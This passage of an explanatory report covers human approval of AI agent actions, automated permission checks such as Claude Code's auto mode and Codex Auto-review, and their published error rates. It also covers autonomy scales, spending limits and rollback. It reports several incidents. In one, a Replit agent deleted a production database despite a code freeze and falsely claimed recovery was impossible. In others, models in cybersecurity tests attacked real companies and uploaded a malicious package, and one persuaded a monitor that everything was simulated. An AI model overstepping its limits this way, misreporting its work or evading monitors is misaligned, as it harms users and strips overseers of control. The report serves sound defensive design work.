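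Uninformative approval requests also contribute to harm in real use. *Don't Let AI Agents YOLO Your Files* (2026) analysed 290 reports of agents harming users' files and found that weak user review contributed to 105. Of those, 80 involved automatic approval that the user had switched on, and 31 involved a request that showed a command but not what it would do to the files. For instance, approving "Run setup.py" allows any code in that file to run, even though the request looks routine.

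Giving reviewers more information doesn't help if it only makes the agent's work look sensible. Grunde-McLaughlin, Mozannar and colleagues (2026), in *Overseeing Agents Without Constant Oversight*, studied people checking a Microsoft agent that operates websites. One participant's order contained unwanted side dishes. The agent's record listed three added items and the participant believed it, although the browser showed only two. The researchers designed a display of the task's requirements and the agent's assumptions. Twelve people found errors faster with it, but their final accuracy didn't meaningfully improve, and when they missed an error they were more confident the agent was right. Participants often justified accepting a wrong answer by saying the agent's process had been reasonable. A link to the original delivery record would probably help the refund clerk more than a tidy account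 of how the agent read it.

### Fewer requests, plans and feedback

A common recommendation is to send people only the risky requests. Microsoft made it in a submission to the US government, according to *The 2026 Singapore Consensus on Global AI Safety Research Priorities* (2026), and *From Delegation to Action Approval* (2026), a study of developers, suggests matching approval to the risk of each action. The fall from 17% to 5% in Anthropic's study supports the idea indirectly. Yan's experiment tested it more directly. A second group saw 10 requests instead of 18 because a model had already let through eight of the necessary actions. These participants still had to judge all seven unrequested actions, and they blocked 53.9% of them, no better than the people who saw all 18 requests. But 18 requests in 11 minutes may be too few to tire anyone, so the result is weak evidence about a clerk's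 whole working day.

A third group set standing rules before the day began. For each of four categories, such as spending money or deleting something, participants chose whether the assistant could act, had to ask, or could never act. They blocked about 20 percentage points less of the unrequested activity than the group asked to approve or reject each action. In 114 of 140 cases they had chosen "ask", which postponed the decision, and when the requests came they approved two thirds of the unrequested actions. They may have felt that their rules already protected them, though Yan didn't test this explanation. Yan also recruited part of this group later than the others.

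Reviewing plans seems to work mainly by preventing problems early. In *Comparing Human Oversight Strategies for Computer-Use Agents*, Chen, Zhang and colleagues (2026) had 48 people supervise agents on live websites under four arrangements. The agents took fewer problematic actions when people reviewed a plan, but plan review did not bring a similar improvement in people's ability to stop the problematic actions that did occur. This is another reason to have software, rather than the clerk, catch any payment that departs from an approved plan.

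Telling reviewers what they missed looks promising, given the rise from 27.8% to 51.4% in the programming study. A shop could plant a false refund claim every few days, block the payment behind the scenes, and tell the clerk afterward. This would also make bad requests less rare and let the shop measure the clerk's catch rate. These experiments didn't test the approach on routine approvals over weeks. The shop would probably have to keep doing it, because one correct task was enough to undo most of the effect of a visible failure.

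Mitchell and colleagues also recommend that organisations rotate reviewers before their attention fades, train them to recognise fatigue, deliberately slow them down at important decisions, and have them do some of the work themselves to keep their skills. Rotation would help if the decline in Anthropic's study came from fatigue, but not if the people who clicked fast had been careless from the first request. The case for training is the weakest of the four, because the older research found that neither instruction nor practice reliably prevented automation bias.

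## Automated checks in place of human approval

A company whose reviewers miss dangerous requests can try to make them more attentive or hand most requests to an automated check. The best-documented check is Claude Code's auto mode, which Anthropic has made the default. OpenAI offers a similar check for Codex, but Codex sends requests to the user by default.

### How auto mode reaches a decision

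Suppose a developer asks Claude Code to speed up a website's search page and put the new version on a test server. The agent will read files, edit some of them, run programs and send code to another machine.

Auto mode lets the agent read files and search text immediately, because these actions can't change anything. It also allows edits inside the project folder, because the developer can inspect and reverse them through version control. Narrow permissions the user has already granted, such as running one formatting program, still apply. Almost everything else goes to the check, including most typed commands, requests to websites and calls to outside services.

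The check starts with a fast filter, in which a model answers only yes or no to whether it should block the action. It is instructed to err toward blocking. If the answer is no, the action runs. If the answer is yes, the model considers the same material again, reasoning step by step, and its second answer determines whether the action runs. Most actions pass the filter, so few have to wait for the slower step.

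In Anthropic's auto mode, a model compares the agent's proposed action with more than twenty rules about harm, such as destroying data, sending it outside the company or interfering with other people's work. It then checks for exceptions and for evidence that the user authorised the action, which must amount to more than the action being useful for the task. In one incident at Anthropic, a user asked an agent to "clean up old branches", meaning old side versions of the code. The agent listed the branches on the shared server and tried to delete every one that matched a pattern, though the user may have meant only the copies on their own computer. Anthropic says auto mode would block that deletion.

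The checking model receives the user's messages and the agent's tool calls, but not the agent's explanations or the results its tools return. Anthropic wanted it to judge the agent's actions rather than its justifications. When Anthropic added the explanations and tool results, the model missed more of the overreaching actions in a set of real cases. A version that received only the tool calls missed the fewest, but it blocked actions the user had clearly asked for.

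After a block, the agent receives the reason and looks for a safer way to continue, so a needless block usually leads to one extra attempt. After three blocks in a row, or twenty in a session, auto mode pauses and Claude Code asks the person for approval again. According to Anthropic's current documentation, *Permission modes*, users can't change these thresholds, and auto mode resumes once the person approves the action. In March, if an unattended overnight run reached a threshold with nobody available to approve actions, Claude Code ended the run. Now it doesn't carry out the blocked action, but the agent continues.

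In auto mode, users can still write a rule that makes Claude Code always ask before running a certain command. The check also enforces limits that the user states in conversation, such as "don't push" (don't send code to the shared repository). But Claude Code condenses long conversations and may drop the message that set the limit, so Anthropic recommends writing a rule for any limit that must hold.

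### The published error rates

A check's false-negative rate is the share of dangerous actions it lets through, and its false-positive rate is the share of harmless actions it blocks. In March 2026, Anthropic measured a false-positive rate of 0.4% for the check on 10,000 real tool calls from its employees' use of Claude Code. To measure the false-negative rate, it used 52 real actions in which an agent had overreached and which an employee had refused at the time or someone had flagged afterward. The check missed 17% of these, and 5.7% of 1,000 artificial attempts to send private data outside the company.

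The fast filter alone would have missed only 6.6% of the 52 dangerous actions, but it would have blocked 8.5% of ordinary ones. The slower reasoning step removes most of these needless blocks but lets a few more dangerous actions through. In most of the misses that Anthropic examined, the check identified the danger but wrongly treated the user as having consented to it.

The 17% rate is imprecise because it is based on only 52 actions. Its 95% confidence interval runs from about 9% to 30%.

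The check had lower miss rates in later tests, which used different material. In August, it missed 11% of the clearly dangerous commands that Anthropic had also shown to its paid testers. Apollo Research, a British AI safety company, inserted artificial attacks into records of real coding work, and Anthropic strengthened the check against the ones that succeeded. The miss rate on Apollo's attacks fell from 12% to 7%. Anthropic did not see some of these attacks while it was improving the check. Among those, the improved check caught about half of the attacks that the earlier version had missed, and missed about 2% of those the earlier version had caught. The improvement therefore seems to extend beyond the attacks Anthropic had seen.

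The 17%, 11% and 7% figures each come from a different set of actions, so they don't establish steady progress. Anthropic warns against treating the 7% as the miss rate in real use. The August results did not include a new false-positive rate. The payroll company Gusto found at least one block in about 10% of its sessions since mid-May, but that figure doesn't separate justified blocks from needless ones.

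### An independent test with ambiguous requests

Ji, Li and colleagues (2026), in *Measuring the Permission Gate*, tested auto mode on 128 everyday tasks in running software systems. In each task the user's aim was clear, but the request left open details such as which systems it covered or how much damage a mistake could do. The agents produced 253 actions that would change something, and the researchers compared auto mode's decision on each with a fixed correct answer.

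Auto mode let through 81.0% of the actions it should have stopped, with a 95% interval from 73.8% to 87.4%. Its check reviewed 160 of the 253 actions. Among those, it missed 70.3% of the dangerous ones and blocked 31.9% of the acceptable ones. These rates are much higher than Anthropic's, mainly because the researchers deliberately chose unclear requests, while Anthropic drew on real work.

Among the reviewed actions, the check missed 70.3% of the dangerous ones and blocked 29.7%, slightly less than the share of acceptable actions it blocked. On these tasks, a block was therefore almost no indication that the action was dangerous. A stricter check would have blocked more of both kinds of action. The sample is small, and the test dates from April, before Anthropic's later improvements, so the current check may do better.

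Users can remove some of the ambiguity by giving specific instructions. A check can compare an agent's action with "Delete the three test servers I created this morning", whereas "tidy up the test servers" leaves the extent of the permission unclear. Anthropic tells users that to approve a blocked action, they must name both the action and the detail that makes it dangerous.

### Ten dangerous actions among 10,000

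Suppose a company's agents propose 10,000 actions, ten of them dangerous, and the check reviews them all. The table applies three pairs of published rates to this example.

| Source of the rates | Dangerous actions missed, out of 10 | Harmless actions blocked, out of 9,990 |
|---|---|---|
| Fast filter alone (Anthropic, March) | 0.7 | 849 |
| Full check (Anthropic, March) | 1.7 | 40 |
| Full check on ambiguous requests (Ji and colleagues) | 7.0 | 3,187 |

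The rates come from different tests, so no row is a prediction of what would happen in a real company. Even within the second row, the rate of needless blocks comes from employees' everyday work and the rate of misses from the 52 hand-picked cases. The number of dangerous actions is invented. If one action in 10,000 were dangerous, the full check would still block about 40 harmless actions in every 10,000, but would miss a dangerous one about once in every 60,000 actions.

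The two kinds of error also have very different consequences. Forty needless blocks mean roughly forty extra attempts by the agent, while a single miss could delete a customer database. The full check makes far fewer errors in total than the fast filter, about 42 against 850, but a company that could be ruined by one dangerous action might reasonably choose the filter and put up with the interruptions.

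The full check would block about 48 actions, roughly one in six of them dangerous. A person could review 48 requests carefully and would see bad ones often enough to stay alert. *Running auto mode in production* (Vorwerck, 2026) describes a similar system that an engineer at the self-driving company Nuro built before auto mode existed. A small model approved routine actions, about 90% of the total, and sent anything sensitive to a person. Auto mode sends a blocked action back to the agent first, which interrupts people less but gives them fewer chances to correct the check. In both systems, no person reviews the dangerous actions that the model approves.

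### How the default changed

Anthropic released auto mode on 24 March 2026 as a research preview for its Team plan. At that time, Claude Code asked for approval before every file change and shell command, a default that Anthropic's *Auto mode for Claude Code* (2026) describes as "purposefully conservative". Anthropic advised people to use the new mode in isolated environments. Its engineers wrote that auto mode was meant for people who would otherwise switch approval off, and that it was arguably a step backward for anyone who reviewed every action carefully.

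By 10 July auto mode was available to all users, and on 7 August Anthropic announced that auto mode would become the default. The change took effect on 14 August for new sessions on the Pro, Max and Team plans (Hall, 2026, *PSA*). Users who had already set a different default kept it, though some were asked once whether to switch. On 22 October Anthropic said that the following week it would make auto mode the default for new sessions in most of its Claude apps on the same three plans.

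In August, auto mode was still optional for enterprise customers and for people who reached Claude Code through Anthropic's programming interface or a cloud provider. Anthropic promised to notify enterprise administrators before that changed. By late November, auto mode was the default on every plan and provider for people who opened a current version of Claude Code in a terminal or in the VS Code editor. Administrators can set a different default for the whole organisation or disable auto mode. Customers with enterprise or pay-per-use accounts may have to pay for the automated check, because its separate requests count toward usage. When Anthropic's servers run the check as part of the agent's own requests, it adds no separate requests.

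Sessions still start with manual approval in two cases: when the organisation uses Anthropic's settings for HIPAA, the US health privacy law, and when the run is unattended and the developer hasn't chosen a mode. In the second case, Claude Code denies any call that needs approval unless the developer has arranged approval in advance.

Even in the August announcement, Anthropic recommended that people review high-stakes changes to production infrastructure themselves. The check blocks production releases by default, but it may allow one that it classifies as authorised by the user. Unless the organisation has written a rule that forces an approval prompt, the user has to remember to leave auto mode before starting risky work.

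Some customers keep human approval for actions that affect other people or could do serious damage. An engineer at Gusto switches out of auto mode when working on live infrastructure and checks each call by hand. An engineer at Nuro does the same before Claude Code sends comments on a colleague's code, and a manager at Garner Health has barred auto mode from approving emails and chat messages. All three appear in Vorwerck's article for Anthropic's own website, so they are likely to be satisfied customers, but they still limit their use of auto mode.

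### Codex keeps the person as the default reviewer

OpenAI uses a sandbox to limit what Codex can reach, and the user controls those limits (Bolin, 2026, *Inside the Codex sandbox*). A separate permission mode determines who decides when Codex asks to go beyond them.

| Mode | What runs without review | Who reviews the rest |
|---|---|---|
| Ask for approval | Edits and routine commands inside the workspace | The user |
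| Approve for me (Auto-review) | The same | A separate reviewer agent |
| Full access | Everything | Nobody |

A read-only profile also lets Codex inspect a project without editing it. OpenAI's *权限*, the Chinese edition of its guide to permissions, recommends "Ask for approval" for most tasks. In the desktop app, a person must enable the other two modes in the settings before selecting one. A developer who never opens the settings therefore gets human approval at the boundary in Codex and an automated check in Claude Code.

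OpenAI's *Auto-review* describes the automated mode as "a reviewer swap, not a permission grant". The sandbox boundary stays the same, and the reviewer sees only requests to cross it. According to OpenAI's *Agent approvals & security*, the reviewer allows low-risk and medium-risk requests if the policy permits them, requires sufficient authorisation from the user for high-risk ones, and refuses critical ones. Unlike Anthropic's check, the reviewer can read what the agent's tools returned and the updates the agent showed the user, and it occasionally looks up missing facts. This gives it more context than Anthropic's check, but also more material that could mislead it.

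The products also differ in what happens when the automated check refuses an action or fails. Codex interrupts the agent's current turn after three refusals in a row, or ten in the last fifty reviews. The user can then approve one retry of a refused action, but Auto-review checks the retry too and may refuse it again. If the review fails or times out, the action doesn't run. CoCo, a coding agent from the data company Snowflake, instead shows the user the normal approval prompt when its automated check fails, according to Snowflake's *Permission modes*.

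In OpenAI's illustrative snapshot of 10,000 actions, Auto-review refused 7 of the 720 requests it reviewed. The agent found a safer way to continue in four cases and asked the user in the other three, so people answered 3 requests instead of 720. In separate tests, Trębacz and colleagues found that Auto-review refused 90.3% of artificial overreaching actions and approved 99.1% of real requests that users had approved. The remaining 0.9% aren't all errors, because users sometimes approve things they shouldn't. Trębacz and colleagues say Auto-review can't guarantee security and isn't meant to stop a model that deliberately hides its aims.

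Anthropic commissioned the firm Trajectory Labs to compare the two products by hiding malicious instructions in material that the agents would read, using 72 scenarios and ten attempts at each. None of the 720 attempts succeeded against any of three Claude models in auto mode. With no check at all, attacks on Anthropic's latest models succeeded only 0.09% of the time on average, so nearly all the resistance came from the models themselves. Auto-review lowered the success rate of attacks on OpenAI's GPT-5.6 Sol from 19.03% with full access to 5.83%. The test left out both companies' own browser protections, and OpenAI updated Auto-review shortly before Anthropic published the results.

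### Where a machine's approval belongs on a scale

Most autonomy scales define their levels by what a person does, so they have no obvious place for a model that approves actions. OpenAI's phrase about swapping the reviewer is accurate about the agent's permissions, which don't change, but the agent's autonomy increases because it can now use them without a person's agreement.

Suppose the shop adds a second model to review refunds, and that model approves a €180 payment while the clerk is at lunch. The refund agent has the same credentials and payment cap as before, but no person agreed to the payment. The agent no longer operates at the human-approval level, even though the second model reviews every refund.

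The agent now has a form of bounded autonomy, but the boundary is less definite. A €50 limit applies the same way every time, and anyone can read it. A model's judgement can vary between similar cases, so the shop can only estimate where the boundary lies by testing. On Sheridan and Verplank's scale, the agent would be at level 7 if the software reports each refund to the clerk and at level 8 if the clerk has to ask. Feng and colleagues' L4 also fits well, because at that level the user hears mainly about obstacles the agent can't get past, such as a run of blocked actions.

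Two of the newer scales are less clear. Shajari's A2 allows outside confirmation equivalent to human approval, and a company could argue that a second model provides it. ExxonMobil's A3 allows some means of limiting the damage instead of approval. Under either scale, the shop might replace its clerk with a model without changing the agent's recorded level. A policy meant to require a person's approval for refunds should therefore use the word "person".

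A higher autonomy level isn't necessarily less safe. The check caught far more dangerous commands than Anthropic's testers did, so a company with inattentive reviewers might suffer less harm after moving up a level. Human reviewers could still do better on ambiguous requests. Because the level only specifies who or what makes the decisions, an organisation can learn how good those decisions are only by testing on its own kind of work.

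### Who answers for a mistake

A shop knows whose decision it was when a clerk approves a bad refund. If a model approves it instead, nobody has examined that payment, so responsibility falls back on whoever put the model in the clerk's place, set its limits and gave the agent its task. The supplier is responsible for how the check works and for publishing its error rates honestly. The Gusto engineer who reviews infrastructure changes by hand says of the user's position, "Ultimately, you're still responsible for what happens."

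That standard is reasonable for someone who chose auto mode and understands its limits. It is harder to apply to a developer whose sessions started in auto mode because the supplier changed the default. Claude Code shows a notice the first time this happens, but closing a notice is weak evidence of an informed choice. The organisation is better placed to decide, because it can set the default for everyone and name a manager responsible for it. That manager should also know which outside systems the check is set to trust. According to Anthropic, the default setting includes only the project folder and its linked repositories, and each service an administrator adds widens what the agent can do without human approval.

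The manager will have to rely mostly on figures from companies that sell both the agent and the check. Ji and colleagues' far less favourable results are a good reason to test the check on the organisation's own tasks before depending on it. The shop should also log that a model approved the refund, because an entry reading only "approved" could leave the clerk answering for a payment they never saw. The Codex app, for example, labels each automatic review with its outcome, such as approved, denied or timed out, and can add the level of risk and how far the user had authorised the action.

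## Deciding which actions an agent may take without approval

Besides using an automated check to assess each action as it comes up, an organisation can decide in advance which actions need a person's approval and set limits on the rest. A single rule for everything the agent does works badly. Requiring approval for all of a refund agent's actions would mean a clerk had to approve every order lookup, while requiring none would let the agent delete customer records without approval.

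### A level for each kind of action

In AI-GRACE, Cuneo and colleagues attach the conditions to each action in a workflow, so permission for one kind of action doesn't extend to another. Their fictional bank would need new tests and a new authorisation before its payment assistant could also invest a client's money, even if the bank reused the software that identifies clients and records transactions.

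Zeltser (2026), in *The Security Autonomy Matrix*, applies the same idea to the agents that security teams use. His example is an agent that removes phishing emails from employees' mailboxes. It can read every mailbox without altering anything, but one wrong deletion could destroy a legitimate message. In a summary for SANS, a cybersecurity training organisation, Zeltser sorts actions into five classes by what a mistake could cost:

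- **Read:** a mistake changes nothing but may expose data.
- **Write:** people may be able to repair the data, at a cost.
- **Send:** nobody can unsend a message.
- **Spend:** the agent can use up a budget before anyone notices.
- **Delete:** the loss may be permanent.

Each class of actions gets its own level, from Manual, where a person does all the work, to Independent, where a person only audits the agent afterward. Zeltser considers the step from Supervised to Conditional the largest, because a Conditional agent no longer needs a person's approval for each action.

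The matrix itself is a table with one row per workflow and five decisions in each row. Zeltser says it would also suit agents outside security. The shop's US store might fill in its refund row like this:

| Decision | Entry for the refund workflow |
|---|---|
| Autonomy | Read orders: Independent. Refund up to $50: Conditional. Refund more than $50: Supervised. Delete records: Manual |
| Accountable person | Head of customer service |
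| Gate | A clerk approves refunds above $50 and can stop any refund that hasn't left yet |
| Residual risk | False claims below $50, limited by a daily total |
| Reevaluation trigger | Five wrong refunds in a month, a new model, or 31 March 2027 |

Under Zeltser's scheme, the agent's permission ends on the date in the last entry unless the head of customer service renews it, which keeps permissions from accumulating. Many organisations have nothing comparable. In a 2026 SANS survey that Zeltser cites, 39% of organisations said they used generative AI for security tasks informally, with no policy, while 41% said they used it under a strict policy.

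The shop would need to divide the "write" class further, because it covers both adding a note to an order and changing the bank account that receives a refund. Assigning levels action by action can also miss harmful combinations. An agent that may read customer records and email couriers could send a courier the records, even though each step is permitted. Cuneo and colleagues therefore require the organisation to judge the whole set of permissions as well, including the order of actions, simultaneous actions and the total amount at risk.

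### Five factors that set the level

**Reversibility** depends partly on speed. Zeltser would let an agent act alone only if people can reverse its mistakes before the damage spreads. He points out that organisations can often make an action more reversible. If the phishing agent quarantines messages instead of deleting them, an administrator can restore a legitimate one, so the agent can handle routine removals alone. The shop could pay small claims in store credit, which it can cancel until the customer spends it, though some customers will be entitled to their money back.

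**The size and spread of the harm** can differ greatly between similar actions. Correcting the return address on one order affects one customer, while correcting it in the template for return labels affects every customer who sends something back that week.

**Ease of checking** matters because being able to reverse an action offers little protection if nobody can tell in time that it was wrong. If a customer says an order never left the warehouse, the dispatch record shows whether that is true. If a customer says a lamp was already broken when they opened the box, no record can confirm it.

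**The sensitivity of the data** matters most for read actions, which otherwise look harmless. Liu and colleagues score it separately in their TrustX risk classification, along with the ways data could leave the system and the risk that an agent combines harmless facts into a revealing one. An order record might contain both a delivery date and a customer's medical purchases, but an agent checking on the delivery needs only the date.

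**Hostile input** is text from someone who wants to misuse the agent. Cuneo and colleagues give the example of a bill containing hidden instructions that lead the banking assistant to alter a payment. The refund agent is more exposed than most because anyone can email it. The phishing agent works entirely on messages that attackers may have written, so even reading is less safe than it seems. The same action may therefore need different autonomy levels depending on what prompted it. The shop could let its agent refund every customer on its product recall list, but require approval when the only evidence is the customer's email. Good past results are also less reassuring when input may be hostile, since an attacker who finds wording that works can reuse it.

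### Two ways to combine the factors

Under the TrustX rules, an agent is high-risk if it has a single top score or runs at Feng and colleagues' L5. Otherwise, it is medium-risk if its highest score is 2 and low-risk if every score is 1. Liu and colleagues also treat an average score of 1.5 or more as medium-risk, but this never changes the result, because an average that high requires at least one score above 1, which already makes the agent medium-risk or higher.

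Liu and colleagues' example of a system that supports clinical or financial decisions has an average score of only 1.42, yet it is high-risk because it reads regulated data. The rule is hard to game, but it depends on scoring each factor correctly. Their sample agent that executes purchases and payments gets a 1 for action authority, the score for read-only or advisory systems, although their scoring guide gives full authority to execute transactions a 3. A 3 would move the agent from medium-risk to high-risk.

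The classification also rates whole agents, so it doesn't show which of the shop agent's actions need approval. Its tiers determine the controls around the agent. Low-risk agents need documentation and activity logs, medium-risk ones also need measures such as an emergency stop, and high-risk ones may need outside validation and the board's consent. A shop could score each action separately, but some of the twelve dimensions, such as whether the agent controls other agents, describe the whole agent. None of the dimensions covers hostile input or how easily people can check the agent's work.

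A much simpler method comes from Yoon (2026), in *How much can you delegate to agents?*, written for the newsletter of the software company PostHog. Yoon asks two questions about each task: is the work easy to check, and is a mistake cheap to undo? The answers lead to one of four levels. Applied to the refund agent, they give these results:

| Task | Easy to check? | Cheap to undo? | Level |
|---|---|---|---|
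| Update an order's tracking status from the courier's records | Yes | Yes | 3: the agent works alone |
| Refund an order that the warehouse confirms it never sent | Yes | No | 2: the agent does the work, with a safety check before the last step |
| Draft a reply to an angry customer | No | Yes | 1: a person reviews the draft |
| Refund a lamp that the customer says arrived broken | No | No | 0: the agent only assists |

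The two refunds use the same tool call but get different autonomy levels, because the shop has good evidence for only one of them. A permission attached to the refund tool alone couldn't distinguish them, so the software would also have to check the warehouse record.

At level 2, the final safety check doesn't have to be a person. When a PostHog engineer had an agent rewrite a central part of the company's database software, he barely read the code because he could check its results automatically. The company then ran the new version in shadow mode and switched to it in stages. Yoon also recommends splitting a task whose parts carry different risks. For example, another engineer moved the core of a customer-facing system by hand and gave agents the repetitive changes that followed.

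Yoon's method leaves out the size of the harm. It gives a $5 refund for a broken mug the same level as a $5,000 refund for broken furniture, although a shop might gladly accept a few mistaken mug refunds to save its clerks' time. The right level also depends partly on the model, contrary to what Yoon says. A better model can't make an action more reversible, since it still can't recall an email, but a model that makes fewer mistakes does less expected harm when it acts without approval.

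Neither method determines how much risk is acceptable. At ExxonMobil, Zheng and colleagues make that a separate decision. Reviewers start from what the system can technically do, ask whether the risk would be acceptable at a given level of autonomy, and choose a lower level if it wouldn't. If the risk is unacceptable even at the lowest level, the developers must redesign the system.

### Why a limit on each refund is not enough

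Once the shop has chosen the actions its agent may take alone, it has to set limits on them. Suppose its US store allows refunds of up to $50 without approval. The agent can issue 200 refunds an hour, and staff take three hours to notice a problem. If the agent wrongly issues $50 refunds at that rate for all three hours, the shop loses $50 × 200 × 3, or $30,000.

Ordinary mistakes would cost far less. If 1% of refunds were wrong, the shop would lose at most $300 on six bad refunds in those three hours. It would lose $30,000 only if a fault affected every refund. For example, the courier's data might fail and make every parcel look lost, or fraudsters might discover a story that always gets the agent to approve a refund. Limits exist to contain faults like these, and the $50 limit alone doesn't do so.

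The table shows the effect of changing one thing at a time.

| Change | Worst loss before staff notice |
|---|---|
| None | $30,000 |
| Limit of $25 per refund | $15,000 |
| At most 60 refunds an hour | $9,000 |
| Staff notice after 30 minutes | $5,000 |
| At most $3,000 in any 24 hours | $3,000 |

A limit on the daily total is the only one of these changes that still caps the day's losses if staff take longer than expected to notice a problem. However, genuine refunds may exceed $3,000 a day in the busy weeks after Christmas, and any above the limit will have to wait for a clerk. Fraudsters could also use up the day's total and delay everyone else's refunds, but delays are easier to repair than a $30,000 loss.

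How the limits are applied matters as much as the amounts. A customer who wants $180 for a lamp could make four claims of $45, so the shop also needs a limit per order. If it runs two copies of the agent, both have to draw on the same daily total, or the possible loss doubles. The software must also subtract each refund from that total before paying it. Otherwise, when $60 remains, two $50 refunds checked at the same moment could both pass.

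Cuneo and colleagues add a circuit breaker, which stops the work automatically when something looks wrong. The shop might set one to stop all refunds if the agent issues more in ten minutes than it usually does in an hour. Cuneo and colleagues also have the bank's system block new payments whenever a required control or the permanent record of payments stops working. If the shop's counter failed and the software kept running, the agent would have no daily limit until someone fixed the counter.

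### Veto windows, notices and rollback

A veto window is a delay during which a person can stop an action that will otherwise go ahead, as at level 6 of Sheridan and Verplank's scale. It protects the shop only if it lasts longer than staff take to notice a problem. If each refund waits 30 minutes, then after three hours the refunds from the first two and a half have gone out, and the shop has lost up to $25,000. If each one waits four hours, staff can still cancel all 600. Customers would hardly notice the delay, because card refunds often take days to arrive. But a four-hour window gives no protection overnight unless someone is on duty or the clock runs only during working hours.

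Notifying people after an agent acts lets them find mistakes that got through. One message per refund would produce up to 200 an hour, and the clerk would soon stop reading them. A running total, compared with the same hour last week, would reveal a fault much sooner. The figures should come from the payment system, because an agent may report a failed payment as successful or leave out one that succeeded. Cuneo and colleagues likewise keep the agent's account of an action separate from the official record.

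Rollback restores an earlier state, and it works best for files and database records that have an earlier copy. Even then, restoring last night's copy of a shop's order database would erase the orders customers placed this morning. After sending a payment or a message, the shop can only ask for the money back or send a correction, and either one is a new action that may fail.

A rollback feature also has to cover the route the agent uses to make changes. In April 2026, a coding agent deleted a live database belonging to the company PocketOS in nine seconds. The agent had found an access token, which works like a password, on the user's computer. According to heise online's *AI agent deletes data*, the company had created the token to manage web addresses and didn't know it could also delete data.

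Railway hosted the database, and its website already gave people 48 hours to undo a deletion. But the agent sent its command through Railway's programming interface, where deletion was immediate. Railway's own account, Abdelwahab's *Your AI wants to nuke your database. Guardrails fix that*, adds that the same command made the customer's backups look unavailable. Nobody had asked the agent to delete anything, and it had treated deletion as a reasonable step toward fixing an unrelated problem. Railway recovered the data. It now applies the 48-hour delay to both routes and keeps backups for longer after a deletion.

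The delay gives people time to reverse the deletion before it becomes permanent, but a customer would still have an outage until someone noticed and restored the database.

### A code freeze that nothing enforced

In July 2025, a Replit agent working for SaaStr, a community for business software companies, deleted a production database. SaaStr's founder, Jason Lemkin, was building an app by telling the agent what he wanted. He had declared a code freeze, meaning that the agent should change nothing, and had repeated the instruction many times, including eleven times in capital letters.

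The freeze was only an instruction in the conversation, and the agent still had direct access to the live data because, unknown to SaaStr, development and production shared one database. When some of its queries returned nothing, the agent ran commands that destroyed the records of 1,206 executives and more than 1,196 companies. It then claimed that recovery was impossible, but Lemkin recovered the data himself (Fortune, 2025).

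Lemkin repeatedly warned the agent not to use a permission, but the agent kept that permission throughout. SaaStr says it had no way to enforce a freeze on Replit at the time. A read-only login would have blocked the deletion even if Lemkin had given no warnings. The agent's false claim about recovery is another reason to test rollback in advance rather than ask the agent whether it works.

Replit's chief executive, Amjad Masad, called the deletion "unacceptable" and said it should never have been possible. The company separated the two databases and added a mode in which the agent can only plan. SaaStr doubted that this mode would enforce a freeze. The separation is the stronger measure. According to Replit's current documentation, the agent can't modify the production database and reads live data from a read-only copy.

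The agent can still change the production database indirectly. If it removes a column from the development database, publishing the app removes that column from production too. Replit flags changes that could destroy data, lets the user test them on a copy, and applies them only after the user approves. This is a sensible place for human approval because publishing happens much less often than editing, and the request identifies the data at risk.

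### A simulation connected to the internet

Anthropic's cybersecurity tests in 2026 failed in a different way, because the block on internet access was supposed to be real. In these tests, a model has to break into a fictional company's computer and retrieve a hidden piece of text. The instructions said the environment was a simulation without internet access, but the machines were online. Anthropic's *Investigating three real-world incidents in our cybersecurity evaluations* (2026) reports that this happened because of a misunderstanding between Anthropic and the firm that built the tests. Anthropic found three real-world incidents among 141,006 test runs, and later a fourth from January.

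In one incident, the fictional target had the same name as a real company. Claude Opus 4.7 attacked the real one in four runs, took credentials, and reached several hundred rows of live data. It recognised that the company was real but carried on. In another, Claude Mythos 5 uploaded a malicious package to PyPI, the public library of Python software. Fifteen real systems installed it within about an hour, and the model used credentials from one of them to enter a security company's systems. A third model scanned about 9,000 targets and broke into one company's application, then stopped when it concluded that the target was real.

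Anthropic at first described the incidents as more an operational failure than a failure of the models, which had been told they were offline. In September, after a longer investigation, it withdrew much of that explanation. It found that the models had interpreted the evidence in ways that favoured continuing and had pursued the task recklessly. When researchers reran parts of the Mythos 5 test with clearer signs that the internet was real, the model generally kept attacking unless the evidence was unambiguous. The third model may have stopped by luck, since it continued in most reruns.

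Both explanations are reasons not to rely on what a model believes about its limits. The false statement in the instructions helped to mislead the models if they were mistaken, and gave them a reason to continue if they were looking for one. The instructions also did not specify which systems the models were allowed to attack, so no rule remained once the claim about the internet turned out to be false.

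Anthropic's *Improving our alignment and security efforts* (2026) acknowledges that the company had relied largely on one layer of defence, the configuration of the test environment. The company now asks testers to confirm before every evaluation that the environment is sealed, and to monitor each run so that they can end it if the model leaves the permitted area. It also asks them to write boundaries as instructions, such as "You should not access the internet", rather than as claims about the environment, because an instruction still applies even if the network is misconfigured. But Lemkin's eleven warnings were also instructions, and they failed, so better wording can supplement a sealed environment but not replace it.

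A real barrier can also fail. OpenAI's models escaped an isolated test environment through a previously unknown software flaw, and Anthropic began its review after OpenAI disclosed the escape. Automated checks add another, imperfect layer of protection. In Anthropic's later tests, Claude Code's auto mode would have blocked two of the three main incidents. A separate monitor that read the models' reasoning missed the Mythos 5 attack because it accepted the model's argument that everything was simulated.

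The shop can check its own limits in an afternoon by logging in to a test copy of the payment system with the agent's permissions and trying to refund $51, pay an unknown card, exceed the daily total and delete an order. If any of these attempts succeeds, the shop's policy sets that limit but the system does not enforce it. The shop should repeat the test on the live system with a small payment between its own accounts, because Anthropic's error was a mismatch between the environment it had described and the one that was running.

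## Raising and lowering an agent's level

Once an organization knows that its limits on an agent hold, it has to decide when to change them. Promotion moves an agent to a higher autonomy level, and demotion moves it to a lower one. Most published schemes promote an agent slowly, based on its record and with a named person's consent, and demote it fast. The weak point is the record, which may reflect lenient reviewers, too few actions, or conditions that have since changed.

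### Five gates between levels

Under the Cloud Security Alliance's Agentic Trust Framework, an agent must pass five gates to move up a level: performance, security, business value, incident record and sign-off.

| Requirement | Intern to Junior | Junior to Senior | Senior to Principal |
|---|---|---|---|
| Minimum time at the lower level | 2 weeks | 4 weeks | 8 weeks |
| Accuracy | None set | Above 95% | Above 99% |
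| Availability | Above 99% | Above 99.5% | Above 99.9% |
| Security tests | Vulnerability assessment, configuration audit | Also a penetration test | Also adversarial testing |
| Business value | Success metrics and a baseline | Also a return-on-investment calculation | The same |
| Critical incidents | None | None | None |
| Sign-off | Technical and business owners | Also the security team | Also the risk committee |

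An agent therefore needs at least 14 weeks to go from observing to running a domain by itself. The step to Senior matters most for the shop, because a Senior agent pays refunds without waiting for the clerk. But the Alliance doesn't require adversarial testing, in which testers try to make the agent misbehave, until the step to Principal. Since anyone can email a refund agent, the shop should run those tests before promoting the agent to Senior.

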